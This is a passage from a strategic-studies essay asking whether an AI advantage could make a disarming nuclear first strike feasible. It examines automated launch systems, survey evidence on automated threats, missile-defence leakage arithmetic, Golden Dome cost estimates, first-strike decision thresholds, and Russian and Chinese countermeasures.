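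AI could also create new weaknesses if states build it into their nuclear command systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. But a 2026 study by two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms might amplify false or misleading data in a crisis, according to a New York Times investigation reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. An attacker might then be able to mislead a rival's leaders without cutting their communications.

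### Retaliation without the leadership

Even a successful decapitation might not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a *letter of last resort* from the prime minister. If the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. A commander might mistake a long communications failure for the destruction of Britain, so cutting London's communications with the submarines could lead to the retaliation that the attacker was trying to prevent. The attacker would not know what the prime minister had ordered.

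The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, had a similar purpose. Once an operator had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Winter-Levy says it triggered retaliation automatically, but Schwartz and Horowitz say it only passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

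A false detection and a communications failure would seldom happen together by chance, but a cyberattack might cause both by feeding the system false readings and cutting its link to Moscow. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation could then cause a nuclear launch by mistake.

Delegating launch authority in advance is a simpler fallback. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed subordinates to launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. An attacker who killed the president could still have faced retaliation, but more people could have started a nuclear war by mistake or by disobeying orders.

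A computer can also mislead leaders who keep launch authority themselves. The Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but gave it selective data that tended to confirm Soviet fears. Schwartz and Horowitz say this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

### Automated threats as a bargaining tool

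States might also automate launches to make their threats more believable, since a computer would launch even when a leader would consider a strike irrational.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin first warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he explicitly threatens a nuclear strike. In some cases Putin would order the strike, and in others an AI system would launch it automatically. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023. In 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more, with less dramatic wording, and 117 members of Parliament.

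In the first survey, respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and they also thought an accidental launch was more likely. Twenty per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin would decide. In the second survey, automation again made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was not statistically significant.

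The MPs thought Russian nuclear use about equally likely in both cases, at 39 per cent for the automated threat and 38.5 per cent for the non-automated one. Yet their support for defying Russia was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or thought that voters would more easily accept backing down to a machine.

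Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation made the threats more credible, but it did so only among the public. The result for MPs is more relevant to what governments would do, and nine points is only about ten people in a sample of 117. The scenario also favoured automation by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, whereas in a real crisis Russia would have to convince NATO that it was.

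If automated threats work, a state losing the AI race could use fairly simple technology to offset some of its rival's advantage, though this would raise the risk of accidental war. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend this, and suggest international limits on automation in nuclear command. They list the United States, Britain, France and China as having made similar policy commitments, but not Russia.

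## Whether missile defence could stop the warheads that survive

If some missiles survived a first strike and their crews could still fire them, the attacker's last protection would be to shoot the warheads down. Pimpale's scheme for a disarming strike depends on being able to do this. The United States has worked on the problem since 1957 and spent about $400 billion on it. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study that the physicist Laura Grego co-chaired, concludes that none of the resulting systems has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental missiles. The study considers only an attack by North Korea with at most ten fairly simple missiles, and predicts that Russia and China would be much harder to defend against.

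### Three chances to intercept

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, and each phase of the flight presents a different obstacle.

In the *boost phase*, a missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. The exhaust is easy to see, and the missile has not yet released its warheads, so one hit can stop them all. But the time is so short that an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air usually has to start within about 500 km of the point where it will hit the missile, and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. Ships and aircraft cannot safely get that close to missiles deep inside Russia or China.

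In the *midcourse phase*, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may be long enough for several attempts to intercept it. But without air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and put the warhead inside one of them. The attacker can also explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth. A one-megaton explosion at 400 km would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 km across, and radars would have difficulty tracking anything behind it.

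The *terminal phase* begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors therefore have to be close to the target, and each site can protect only a city or a military base.

### Why Israel's record doesn't transfer

Aschenbrenner's example of a near-perfect defence is Israel's against Iran in April 2024, when most of the incoming weapons were slow drones and cruise missiles. According to the American Physical Society, Iran also launched about 120 ballistic missiles, about half of which failed on their own. Israel and its partners intercepted perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets and did little damage, because they carried conventional explosives and mostly struck air bases.

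Israel's Iron Dome has an easier task still. It targets rockets that travel at about 1 km per second and carry about 10 kg of explosive, whereas an intercontinental missile's warhead arrives at more than 7 km per second and can be a million times as powerful. Iron Dome also operates inside the atmosphere, where balloons don't work as decoys. It reportedly disables 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, but only 40 to 45 per cent of those fired at the area it protects.

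The United States is more than 400 times the size of Israel, so it cannot put short-range interceptors everywhere. It also has much less room for error, since a single warhead over a large city could kill a million people.

### The leakage sum

Suppose each interceptor has a chance *p* of destroying its target, and the defender fires *n* interceptors at each warhead. If every shot succeeds or fails independently, the share of warheads that get through is (1 − p)^n.

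With p = 0.6 and n = 4, the share of warheads that get through is 0.4^4, or 2.56 per cent. Against 100 warheads, the defender needs 400 interceptors, and about 2.6 warheads get through on average. The chance of stopping all 100 is about 7 per cent. Firing eight interceptors at each warhead, 800 in total, would raise it to about 94 per cent.

The defender could save interceptors by firing one at each warhead, checking whether it hit, and firing again only if it missed. With up to four shots per warhead, this would use about 160 interceptors on average instead of 400. But the current American system has never been tested this way, and it probably lacks sensors that can reliably confirm a hit.

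Firing extra interceptors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that real countermeasures expose a design flaw that makes every interceptor useless, and that otherwise each one works 75 per cent of the time. The average success rate is still 60 per cent, but there is now a 20 per cent chance that all 100 warheads get through, and more interceptors would not reduce that chance.

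Decoys also make shots fail together. If the defender mistakes a decoy for the warhead, all four interceptors go after the wrong object. With a 10 per cent chance of that mistake for each warhead, about 12 of the 100 warheads get through instead of 2.6. If each warhead has nine decoys, firing four interceptors at every object would take 4,000 interceptors. If the defender had only 400 and fired one at each of 400 objects chosen at random, about 76 of the warheads would get through.

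### The interceptors that exist

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, and each costs about $70 million. Interceptors have destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, a success rate of 55 per cent, which is the figure Pimpale uses.

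Interceptors might do worse in a war than in tests. Only two of the tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Only one test fired two interceptors at the same target, and none involved several incoming missiles. Tests are rare because they cost $200 million to $300 million each, whereas the Navy tests its Trident missile about five times a year.

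The Pentagon's testing office is more positive about small attacks, and says the system has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The Navy may be able to add to this defence. In 2020 one of its ships destroyed an intercontinental-range target with an SM-3 IIA interceptor, though under highly favourable conditions. Dozens of ships could carry these interceptors, but the interceptors would have the same difficulty with decoys.

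### Why most interceptors in orbit are out of position

Interceptors in orbit could get close enough to missiles launched deep inland to hit them before they release decoys. But a satellite low enough to do this cannot stay above one place, because it circles the Earth about every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it.

The American Physical Society models an orbiting interceptor that can reach a liquid-fuel missile about 1,000 km away. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 million km², less than 1 per cent of the area the interceptors pass over, so each one is out of reach of any given launch site more than 99 per cent of the time. The society calculates that it takes at least 400 interceptors to guarantee that one is always close enough, although on average three or four of the 400 would be.

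Solid-fuel missiles finish burning sooner than liquid-fuel ones. An interceptor designed to hit a missile while it is still burning has about 220 seconds to reach North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 but only about 120 seconds to reach its solid-fuel Hwasong-18. The interceptor spends some of that time accelerating, so against the Hwasong-18 it gets only about half as far and covers a quarter of the area. The defender therefore needs four times as many interceptors.

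| Missiles launched together | Interceptors, if they fire at once | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that every interceptor works and that Alaska and some northern cities are left undefended. The number needed depends on how many missiles the attacker launches together, because after about 200 seconds other satellites have moved into place. An attacker would therefore do best to launch everything at once.

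Grego and her colleagues conclude that this arrangement strongly favours the attacker. They estimate that adding one missile costs the attacker about $20 million, while matching it costs the defender about 1,000 times as much. Cheaper commercial rockets and satellites might reduce the defender's costs tenfold or more, but they doubt that satellites built this way would be reliable enough.

### Golden Dome

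In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit. By May he was promising that the system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and be operational before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. A participant at a Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025) roundtable recalled that officials had described the architecture to industry as a space layer, an "upper layer" and an "under layer".

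The first stage, due by 2028, is much less ambitious. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, intends it to deter a decapitation strike or a limited attack by a rogue state. It will mostly connect and upgrade equipment the military already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add new sensors and weapons such as lasers. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035, of which Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026. A defence against decapitation would protect America's ability to retaliate more than it would weaken a rival's.

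The interceptors meant for orbit are still at an early stage. In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies to develop prototypes, and the companies are competing for $3.2 billion. The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and two others from the group writing software to control the satellites, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. It also dropped Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the group working on how to launch interceptors from a spacecraft. They had failed a first round that tested components such as engines and basic software. Firefly is one of the two companies whose accounts Pimpale used. Lockheed Martin, Anduril and True Anomaly are still competing.

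No country has deployed such a system. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the orbital interceptors if they cost too much, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports. It adds that Democrats, who are due to take control of Congress in January, have doubts about the cost and the need.

### What the independent estimates assume

Many details of Golden Dome are secret, so independent analysts have had to design their own versions. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that about $720 billion of that would go to the orbital layer, which would have 7,800 satellites at $22 million each. The satellites would orbit so low that air resistance would bring them down after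 five years, so the United States would have to buy the constellation four times in 20 years.

The orbital layer in the $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate could engage ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. Its 7,800 interceptors work out to 780 per missile, which is between the American Physical Society's minimums for liquid-fuelled and solid-fuelled missiles. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reports that, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the system it costed could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. The CBO's estimate may differ from the official one simply because the Pentagon is planning a smaller system.

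Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated the cost of several missile defence designs in 2025. The most ambitious, meant to stop every kind of air and missile attack, would cost $3.6 trillion over 20 years and still not be 100 per cent effective, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). It would include 85,400 interceptors in orbit, according to Briefly's *Trump's Golden Dome will cost 10 to 100 times more than the Manhattan Project*. At the budget office's ratio, that many interceptors could engage about 110 missiles at once, less than a third of the number of silos in China.

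Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, matched interceptor constellations to particular threats, including mobile North Korean missiles and Chinese silos. They found that the defender would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending largely on how long the missiles burn. The initial cost would be tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

They also consider the orbital part of Golden Dome more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme that grew out of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s. Each Brilliant Pebbles satellite would have carried its own sensors to detect a launch without help from other satellites. Launching enough of them was extremely difficult at the time. SpaceX's Starlink network now has more than 10,000 satellites, so launching thousands is no longer the main obstacle. The budget office assumes a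 launch price of $500 per kilogram, according to Payload. If each satellite weighed about 600 kg, as in the American Physical Society's calculations, launching it would cost $300,000, a tiny part of the satellite's $22 million price. Most of the remaining cost comes from building and replacing the satellites.

### The case for building it

Supporters argue that technology has changed since Brilliant Pebbles. The Atlantic Council says that cheap launches, better sensors and communications, and advances in computing and AI have made a layered defence achievable. It wants the system to defend against China and Russia as well as North Korea and Iran, whose leaders might be impossible to deter in the usual way.

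Supporters also say missile defence does not have to be perfect to be useful. Tom Karako of CSIS told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence can protect the whole country all the time. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defences deter attacks and give leaders more time and options in a crisis. A government that can stop one or two missiles, for example, does not have to choose between accepting the loss of a city and striking first. The Hudson Institute asks whether the money would be better spent on more offensive missiles, since the United States now relies mainly on the threat of nuclear retaliation.

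This is a reasonable case for a limited defence, particularly against North Korea or an accidental launch, but it is weaker against a large rival that can add missiles. Grego and her colleagues point out that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, while rivals start reacting to it immediately. Guetlein himself says that firing interceptors worth millions of dollars at cheaper weapons cannot work over the long term. A leader that wants only to limit damage would still gain something from a partial defence.

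### What AI could change

AI might help most with telling warheads from decoys. The part of a current interceptor that hits the warhead can detect its target only as a point of light until the last few seconds, and it can receive little information from other sensors. Better software could combine radar and infrared readings from the whole midcourse phase and compare how each object tumbles, cools and reflects light. In the earlier calculation, cutting the chance of choosing the wrong object from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the number of warheads that get through from about 12 to between three and four.

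But the defender is unlikely to have examples of the attacker's real decoys to train the software on. The attacker can also disguise the warhead, or make every object look different so that there is no standard appearance to learn. If a balloon with a warhead inside gives the same readings as an empty one, AI can only guess which is which.

AI could also speed up the decision to fire. The American Physical Society says machine learning might help estimate a missile's path faster, though nobody has measured by how much. The society estimates that removing the 30 seconds allowed for a decision would reduce the constellation needed against ten solid-fuel missiles from 36,000 interceptors to 16,000. But that would mean letting a machine fire almost automatically. If it mistook a satellite launch for an attack, it could send interceptors over China or Russia during a crisis.

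Cheaper production would help too, but the cost-exchange ratio is far worse for interceptors in orbit than in Pimpale's example, where the interceptor cost ten times as much as the missile. If AI cut the price of the budget office's satellite tenfold, to $2.2 million, the 780 satellites needed for each missile would still cost about $1.7 billion. That is about 86 times the price of a $20 million missile, assuming AI did not make the missile cheaper too.

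Physics limits how light an interceptor can be. A rocket's starting mass divided by its final mass must be at least e^(v/u), where *v* is its total change in speed and *u* is its exhaust speed. The American Physical Society's interceptor needs 4 km per second to reach the missile and another 2.5 to steer into it. With an exhaust speed of 3 km per second, it must start almost nine times as heavy as it finishes. AI might design lighter sensors, but the interceptor would still need several times its final weight in fuel. The physicist David Wright used this kind of argument against a Booz Allen Hamilton proposal for small, cheap interceptors, according to *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, a summary of his 2026 paper.

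Even with AI, satellites would still move out of position and would have to reach a missile while its engines were burning. A rival could shorten the burn by switching to solid fuel. It could also attack the satellites, perhaps while the leader was still launching them, or use weapons that avoid the defences, as Russia is trying to do.

### Defending against a weakened retaliation

A state that strikes first has to stop only the missiles its strike missed. In the earlier example, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos left about 20 intact. If each of the 20 surviving missiles carried one warhead, the 44 American interceptors could fire two at each. With a 55 per cent success rate and independent failures, about four warheads would get through. If each warhead had nine convincing decoys, about 18 would get through.

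A large AI lead could improve these odds considerably. If AI could identify every decoy and the United States had five times as many interceptors, the United States could fire ten at each warhead. By the leakage calculation, the chance of any warhead getting through would be less than 1 per cent. The American Physical Society notes that American ground-based and naval interceptors could greatly outnumber the Chinese missiles expected to survive an American first strike. Chinese planners therefore have reason to worry even about defences that could not stop a full attack.

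However, that result again depends on the shots failing independently. A design flaw shared by every interceptor could still let all 20 warheads through.

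## How complete and how certain a first strike would have to be

Pimpale counts a first strike as successful if it destroys almost all of the rival's nuclear forces and the attacker suffers no unacceptable damage in return. How much damage is unacceptable and how sure a leader would want to be of avoiding it are political questions, but arithmetic narrows the range of possible answers.

### From surviving warheads to lost cities

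Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, about as many as China has now. A strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 30. If missile defences then stop 90 per cent of those, three land. The table shows how many of the 600 would land on average for other combinations.

| Share destroyed before launch | No defence | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |
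| 95% | 30 | 15 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

If each of the 600 warheads had an independent 1-in-200 chance of landing, the attacker would lose three cities on average but could lose more or fewer. The chance that no warhead landed would be only 5 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of landing to about 1 in 11,700.

Warheads on the same submarine also survive or are destroyed together. In the earlier example of China's six missile submarines, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one but only a 74 per cent chance of destroying all six. Each submarine carries about 12 warheads, by SIPRI's estimates, so an average of 3.6 would survive, but the actual number would be either zero or at least 12. If defences had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each surviving warhead, fewer than 0.4 would land on average, but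 there would still be a 20 per cent chance that at least one did.

A single hidden flaw could make the spread of outcomes much wider. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has discovered how the attacker tracks its weapons, in which case the strike would destroy none of them, and that otherwise it would destroy them all. With the same defences, the average number of warheads landing would still be three, but there would be a 5 per cent chance of 60 landing.

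### When a strike would be worth the risk

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a formula for when a first strike pays. The attack costs I whatever happens. With probability π it disarms the rival and wins a prize worth V. Otherwise the rival retaliates and does damage D. Tan gives waiting a value of zero, on the assumption that a state that doesn't attack survives. Attacking is then worthwhile if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, which means that

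V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

This is Brodie's reasoning, except that the attacker loses something by attacking even if there is no retaliation, and wins the prize only if it avoids retaliation. The table uses D = 100 and I = 1.

| Chance of success (π) | Calculation | The prize must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 50) / 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.9 | (1 + 10) / 0.9 | 12.2 |
| 0.99 | (1 + 1) / 0.99 | 2.02 |

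If a first strike had even odds of success, the gain would have to be worth more than the attacker would lose in a nuclear war, and almost nothing is worth that much. If the chance of success were 99 per cent, a gain worth about a fiftieth of that loss would be enough. Raising the chance from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the required gain sixfold, so AI could greatly increase the temptation to strike even if the plan already seemed likely to work.

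The most important omission is the fear of being struck first. If the rival has a chance *q* of attacking while the leader waits, and that attack would also do damage D, the expected damage from waiting is qD. The threshold becomes (I + (1 − π − q)D) / π. With a 90 per cent chance of success, it falls from 12.2 to 6.7 if q is 5 per cent, and to zero if q is 11 per cent, when the leader would attack even if it expected to win nothing.

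The weaker side has the same incentive to strike early. *Superintelligence vs the Second Strike* suggests that if the United States had suddenly acquired modern missiles in the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union would also have been tempted to attack first. Each government's fear would raise the other's estimate of q.

Tan's main subject is the race to build AGI, where waiting offers no such safety. If the winner's AI caused a global disaster, the loser would suffer just as much, so the damage cancels out when a government compares racing with waiting. In a winner-take-all race, the threshold is only I/π, where π is now the chance that the AI is safe. The AI race could also affect the decision to launch a nuclear strike. A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it helpless would value waiting at less than zero, and might accept worse odds in a strike.

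The formula also treats a strike as a complete success or a complete failure. Much of the disagreement about superiority concerns what lies between.

### Two cities or twenty

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. He said their view has long been US government policy but has less support among academics.

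Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, argue that the United States should not pursue this capability against China. They first ask at what point preventing further destruction stops making a meaningful difference. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, set that point at the loss of 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American analysts estimated that 200 one-megaton warheads could cause this much destruction. The threshold mostly reflected how little damage extra warheads would add, and McNamara's analysts had not worked out how much damage Soviet leaders would tolerate. Later studies that included fires found that 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of Americans.

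Glaser and Fetter use a range instead of one threshold, from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities up to those 40 megatons. Even the smaller attack could do damage far beyond the cities it hit, because the ten largest metropolitan areas produce more than a third of American output.

China has since made the task harder. In 2015 it had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, so the United States could have limited the number getting through to ten by stopping 78 per cent of them. Against 600 warheads, the same limit would require stopping 98 per cent. In 2022 war games over Taiwan, described by Prawdzik (2023) in *Wargame Report*, the larger arsenal was more likely to survive and gave the teams playing China more ways to threaten limited nuclear use.

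Glaser and Fetter distinguish two decisions. The first is whether to start something that might bring retaliation. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought a decision that led to the loss of even one city would be a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". Glaser and Fetter agree that hardly anything would be worth losing a city. They cite a memo in which Clark Clifford, who later became defense secretary, claimed that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if the United States could reduce its own deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. They ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million.

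The other decision arises when a leader thinks a massive attack may already be coming. Waiting risks suffering a first strike, while striking first means certainly suffering a weaker retaliation. If a Chinese first strike would destroy 20 American cities and Chinese retaliation only two, striking first reduces the expected number of American cities lost once the chance of a Chinese attack exceeds 10 per cent. Damage limitation could therefore push a frightened president to strike during a war over Taiwan, even if it were useless as a reason to start one. Talmadge (2019) makes the related point that the American preference for damage limitation doesn't mean Washington intends to start a nuclear war.

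Glaser and Fetter conclude that the United States should give up the capability. They expect China's mobile missiles to erode it and think American and allied conventional forces can deter most Chinese attacks without it. They also warn that the capability would give both governments reasons to use nuclear weapons early.

Three critics replied in *Correspondence* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017). Kroenig denied that any threshold exists. He argued that any president would want to save as much of the country as possible, and that nobody can seriously call saving millions of lives irrelevant.

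Green and Long's reply is stronger because it requires less of the technology. They argue that a state can gain leverage from only a reasonable chance of limiting the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, as long as its rival has no such chance. The rival just has to believe that, in desperation, the state would be more willing to gamble.

The size of that leverage depends on the odds. Suppose AI gives the United States a 30 per cent chance of losing two cities in a nuclear war instead of 20. Its expected loss falls from 20 cities to 14.6, so if it would previously have accepted a 5 per cent risk of war over some dispute, it should now accept almost 7 per cent. This advantage is small, and a rival that cared somewhat more about the dispute could cancel it.

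Glaser and Fetter accept that unequal vulnerability can affect bargaining, but expect it to have little effect as long as American losses would still be enormous. They also reply to Kroenig that saving lives now is worth more than saving lives in a ruined country, where survivors face famine and disease. The effort could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade and, most importantly, they think it would make war more likely.

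Whether that last objection succeeds depends on how much damage the capability prevents. Reducing the loss from 20 cities to two lowers expected losses unless it also makes war more than ten times as likely, but reducing it from 200 to 180 raises them if war becomes just 12 per cent more likely. Glaser and Fetter think damage limitation can be worth pursuing against a small arsenal. A large enough AI lead might put the United States in that position against China, which would weaken their case for giving the capability up.

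### Whether a leader could trust the plan

A president would have to decide using somebody's estimate of π, with little evidence to check it against. To be 95 per cent confident that a component works at least 99 per cent of the time, engineers need about 300 successful tests in a row. Even the main American missile defence system has had only 20 tests against targets. Nobody can test the complete strike, because that would mean destroying every submarine, launcher and silo at once.

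An AI system could run millions of simulated strikes, but they would all share any false assumption about the rival. Suppose the system reports a 99 per cent chance of success, and the president thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has made an error that would make the strike fail, such as missing a new kind of decoy. The president's own estimate should be 89 per cent. In Tan's formula, with D and I as before, the threshold rises from about 2 to more than 13. Reducing the president's doubt would do more to make a strike attractive than raising the system's reported figure from 99 to 99.9 per cent.

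SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) lists reliability, transparency and false results among the main concerns about AI in nuclear command systems. For a first strike, the most dangerous error is a false negative, because the attacker wouldn't know about a submarine the system had missed. Checking the results with a second AI system would help only if it made different mistakes, and two systems trained on the same data might make the same ones.

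If a system correctly predicted the movements of a rival's launchers for several years, and spies and satellites kept confirming the results, a president might come to trust its predictions about launchers. But it would have earned that trust in peacetime, and its predictions might not be as accurate in a crisis.

### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

From 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Experts often compare a future lead in superintelligence to that period, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The United States neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor forced it to accept American terms across Europe. In 1948 Moscow even blockaded West Berlin, though it did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city.

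Part of the reason was practical. According to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence*, the United States had no real stockpile of bombs in 1945, and bringing troops home took priority over building more. An early war plan, Pincher, relied on an atomic air offensive, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* notes that it required forward bases that were not yet available. Planners also feared that Soviet tanks would overrun Western Europe. An atomic attack might therefore have started a long war without winning it.

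Americans were also reluctant to strike first. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945 but conflicted with an ideal of never striking first, so leaders often advocated it only in cryptic terms. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate*, a chapter in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, describes two contradictory attitudes that Americans held by 1949. They saw the bomb as a weapon for aggressors, at odds with their constitutional and military practice, but also as a cheap and valuable means of keeping order. Winter-Levy adds that leaders did not want another war.

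Most of the practical obstacles to a first strike are gone, now that the United States has a large arsenal and long-range missiles. One remains in a different form, because US allies are still exposed to retaliation. Glaser and Fetter point out that even when the United States could destroy most of China's long-range missiles, China had mobile missiles that were much harder to destroy and could hit Japan, Taiwan and Guam, so a strike that protected American cities might still have led to the destruction of Tokyo.

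The reluctance to strike first could also persist, and it may matter more than the examples so far suggest. The United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear in the 1940s, so in Tan's terms either a low chance of success or a high cost of attacking held it back. AI could raise the chance of success but would do little to make an unprovoked attack more acceptable to the public. If the cost of attacking were 20 instead of 1, the prize would have to be worth more than 21, instead of 2, to justify a strike with a 99 per cent chance of success.

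The later American advantage over China is a closer precedent, because by then the United States had plenty of missiles and China could retaliate. Glaser and Fetter estimated a 55 to 95 per cent chance that an American strike would destroy all of China's 20 or so silo-based missiles. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modelled Soviet attacks on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. It concluded that China set a very low standard for effective deterrence.

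No attack came, which could mean that a modest doubt is enough to deter, or that neither power stood to gain anything worth a nuclear war. Wu himself warns in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the doubt has to be large enough. The Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, when China had the bomb but little ability to deliver it. He writes that Washington and Moscow began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed intermediate-range missiles in the 1970s.

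### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Scholars disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for a state that thinks it could disarm a rival. Some, such as Tannenwald, describe a *taboo*, a moral norm that makes using nuclear weapons seem unacceptable. Others describe a *tradition of non-use*, in which leaders hold back because using the weapons would set a dangerous precedent, encourage other countries to build them or damage the user's reputation. According to Avey's contribution to Shimko and colleagues, Lebovic rejects the stronger claim of a taboo but expects the United States to face harmful consequences if it breaks the tradition. Avey adds that some scholars think the two differ only in degree.

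If leaders see nuclear use as taboo, they may refuse to consider a strike whatever its odds of success. If they are only following a tradition of non-use, breaking it is one of the harms included in I, and a large enough gain could outweigh it. Smaller and more accurate warheads might do less damage to the attacker's reputation because they would kill fewer people. But the strike would still set a precedent, and using such warheads might make that precedent worse by suggesting that nuclear weapons are usable.

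China has relied partly on this restraint. Its approach to nuclear weapons emphasises the taboo and puts political control of the weapons ahead of their ability to survive an attack, according to the summary of a talk by Wu in the Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*. Nobody knows how well the restraint would hold if AI made a first strike tempting, because no leader has yet had a convincing plan to disarm a major nuclear rival with little loss.

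A state with such a plan might try to coerce its rival without firing anything. The taboo would make coercion harder too, because the threat would work only if the rival believed the leader would break the taboo. A rival that believed this might give in, but it might also put its weapons on alert and prepare to use them first.

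## How Russia and China have responded to US defences and counterforce

In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had kept American and Russian missile defences too small to stop a large attack. American warheads were also becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. Russia and China have therefore spent more than 20 years facing a milder version of the threat that AI might create. Their responses are the best available evidence on whether a threatened state can restore its second-strike capability.

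### The weapons Putin announced in 2018

In March 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Four of them have intercontinental range, and each would get past missile defences in a different way.

*Avangard* is a glider. A missile carries it up and releases it, and it then flies through the upper atmosphere, too low for American interceptors that hit their targets in space, and can turn on the way. According to *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy* (2026), a post on the analyst Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, local warnings have mentioned tests of this kind since 2004. The last test was in December 2018, and Russia apparently planned another for September 2026 but cancelled it. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 12 deployed Avangards,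 the first from 2019. The 2004 tests came only two years after the treaty ended, which is a very short time to build a new glider, so Russia had probably started work before then.

Sarmat is a very large missile meant to replace the Soviet Voevoda, which entered service in 1988. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) expect it to carry up to ten warheads as well as decoys. If so, five Sarmats could carry more warheads than the United States has ground-based interceptors. Russian officials say that Sarmat can overcome "existing and future missile defence systems" (Janes, 2026) and that it could attack over the South Pole, where American defences are thinner. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the extreme range is more useful for publicity than for war.

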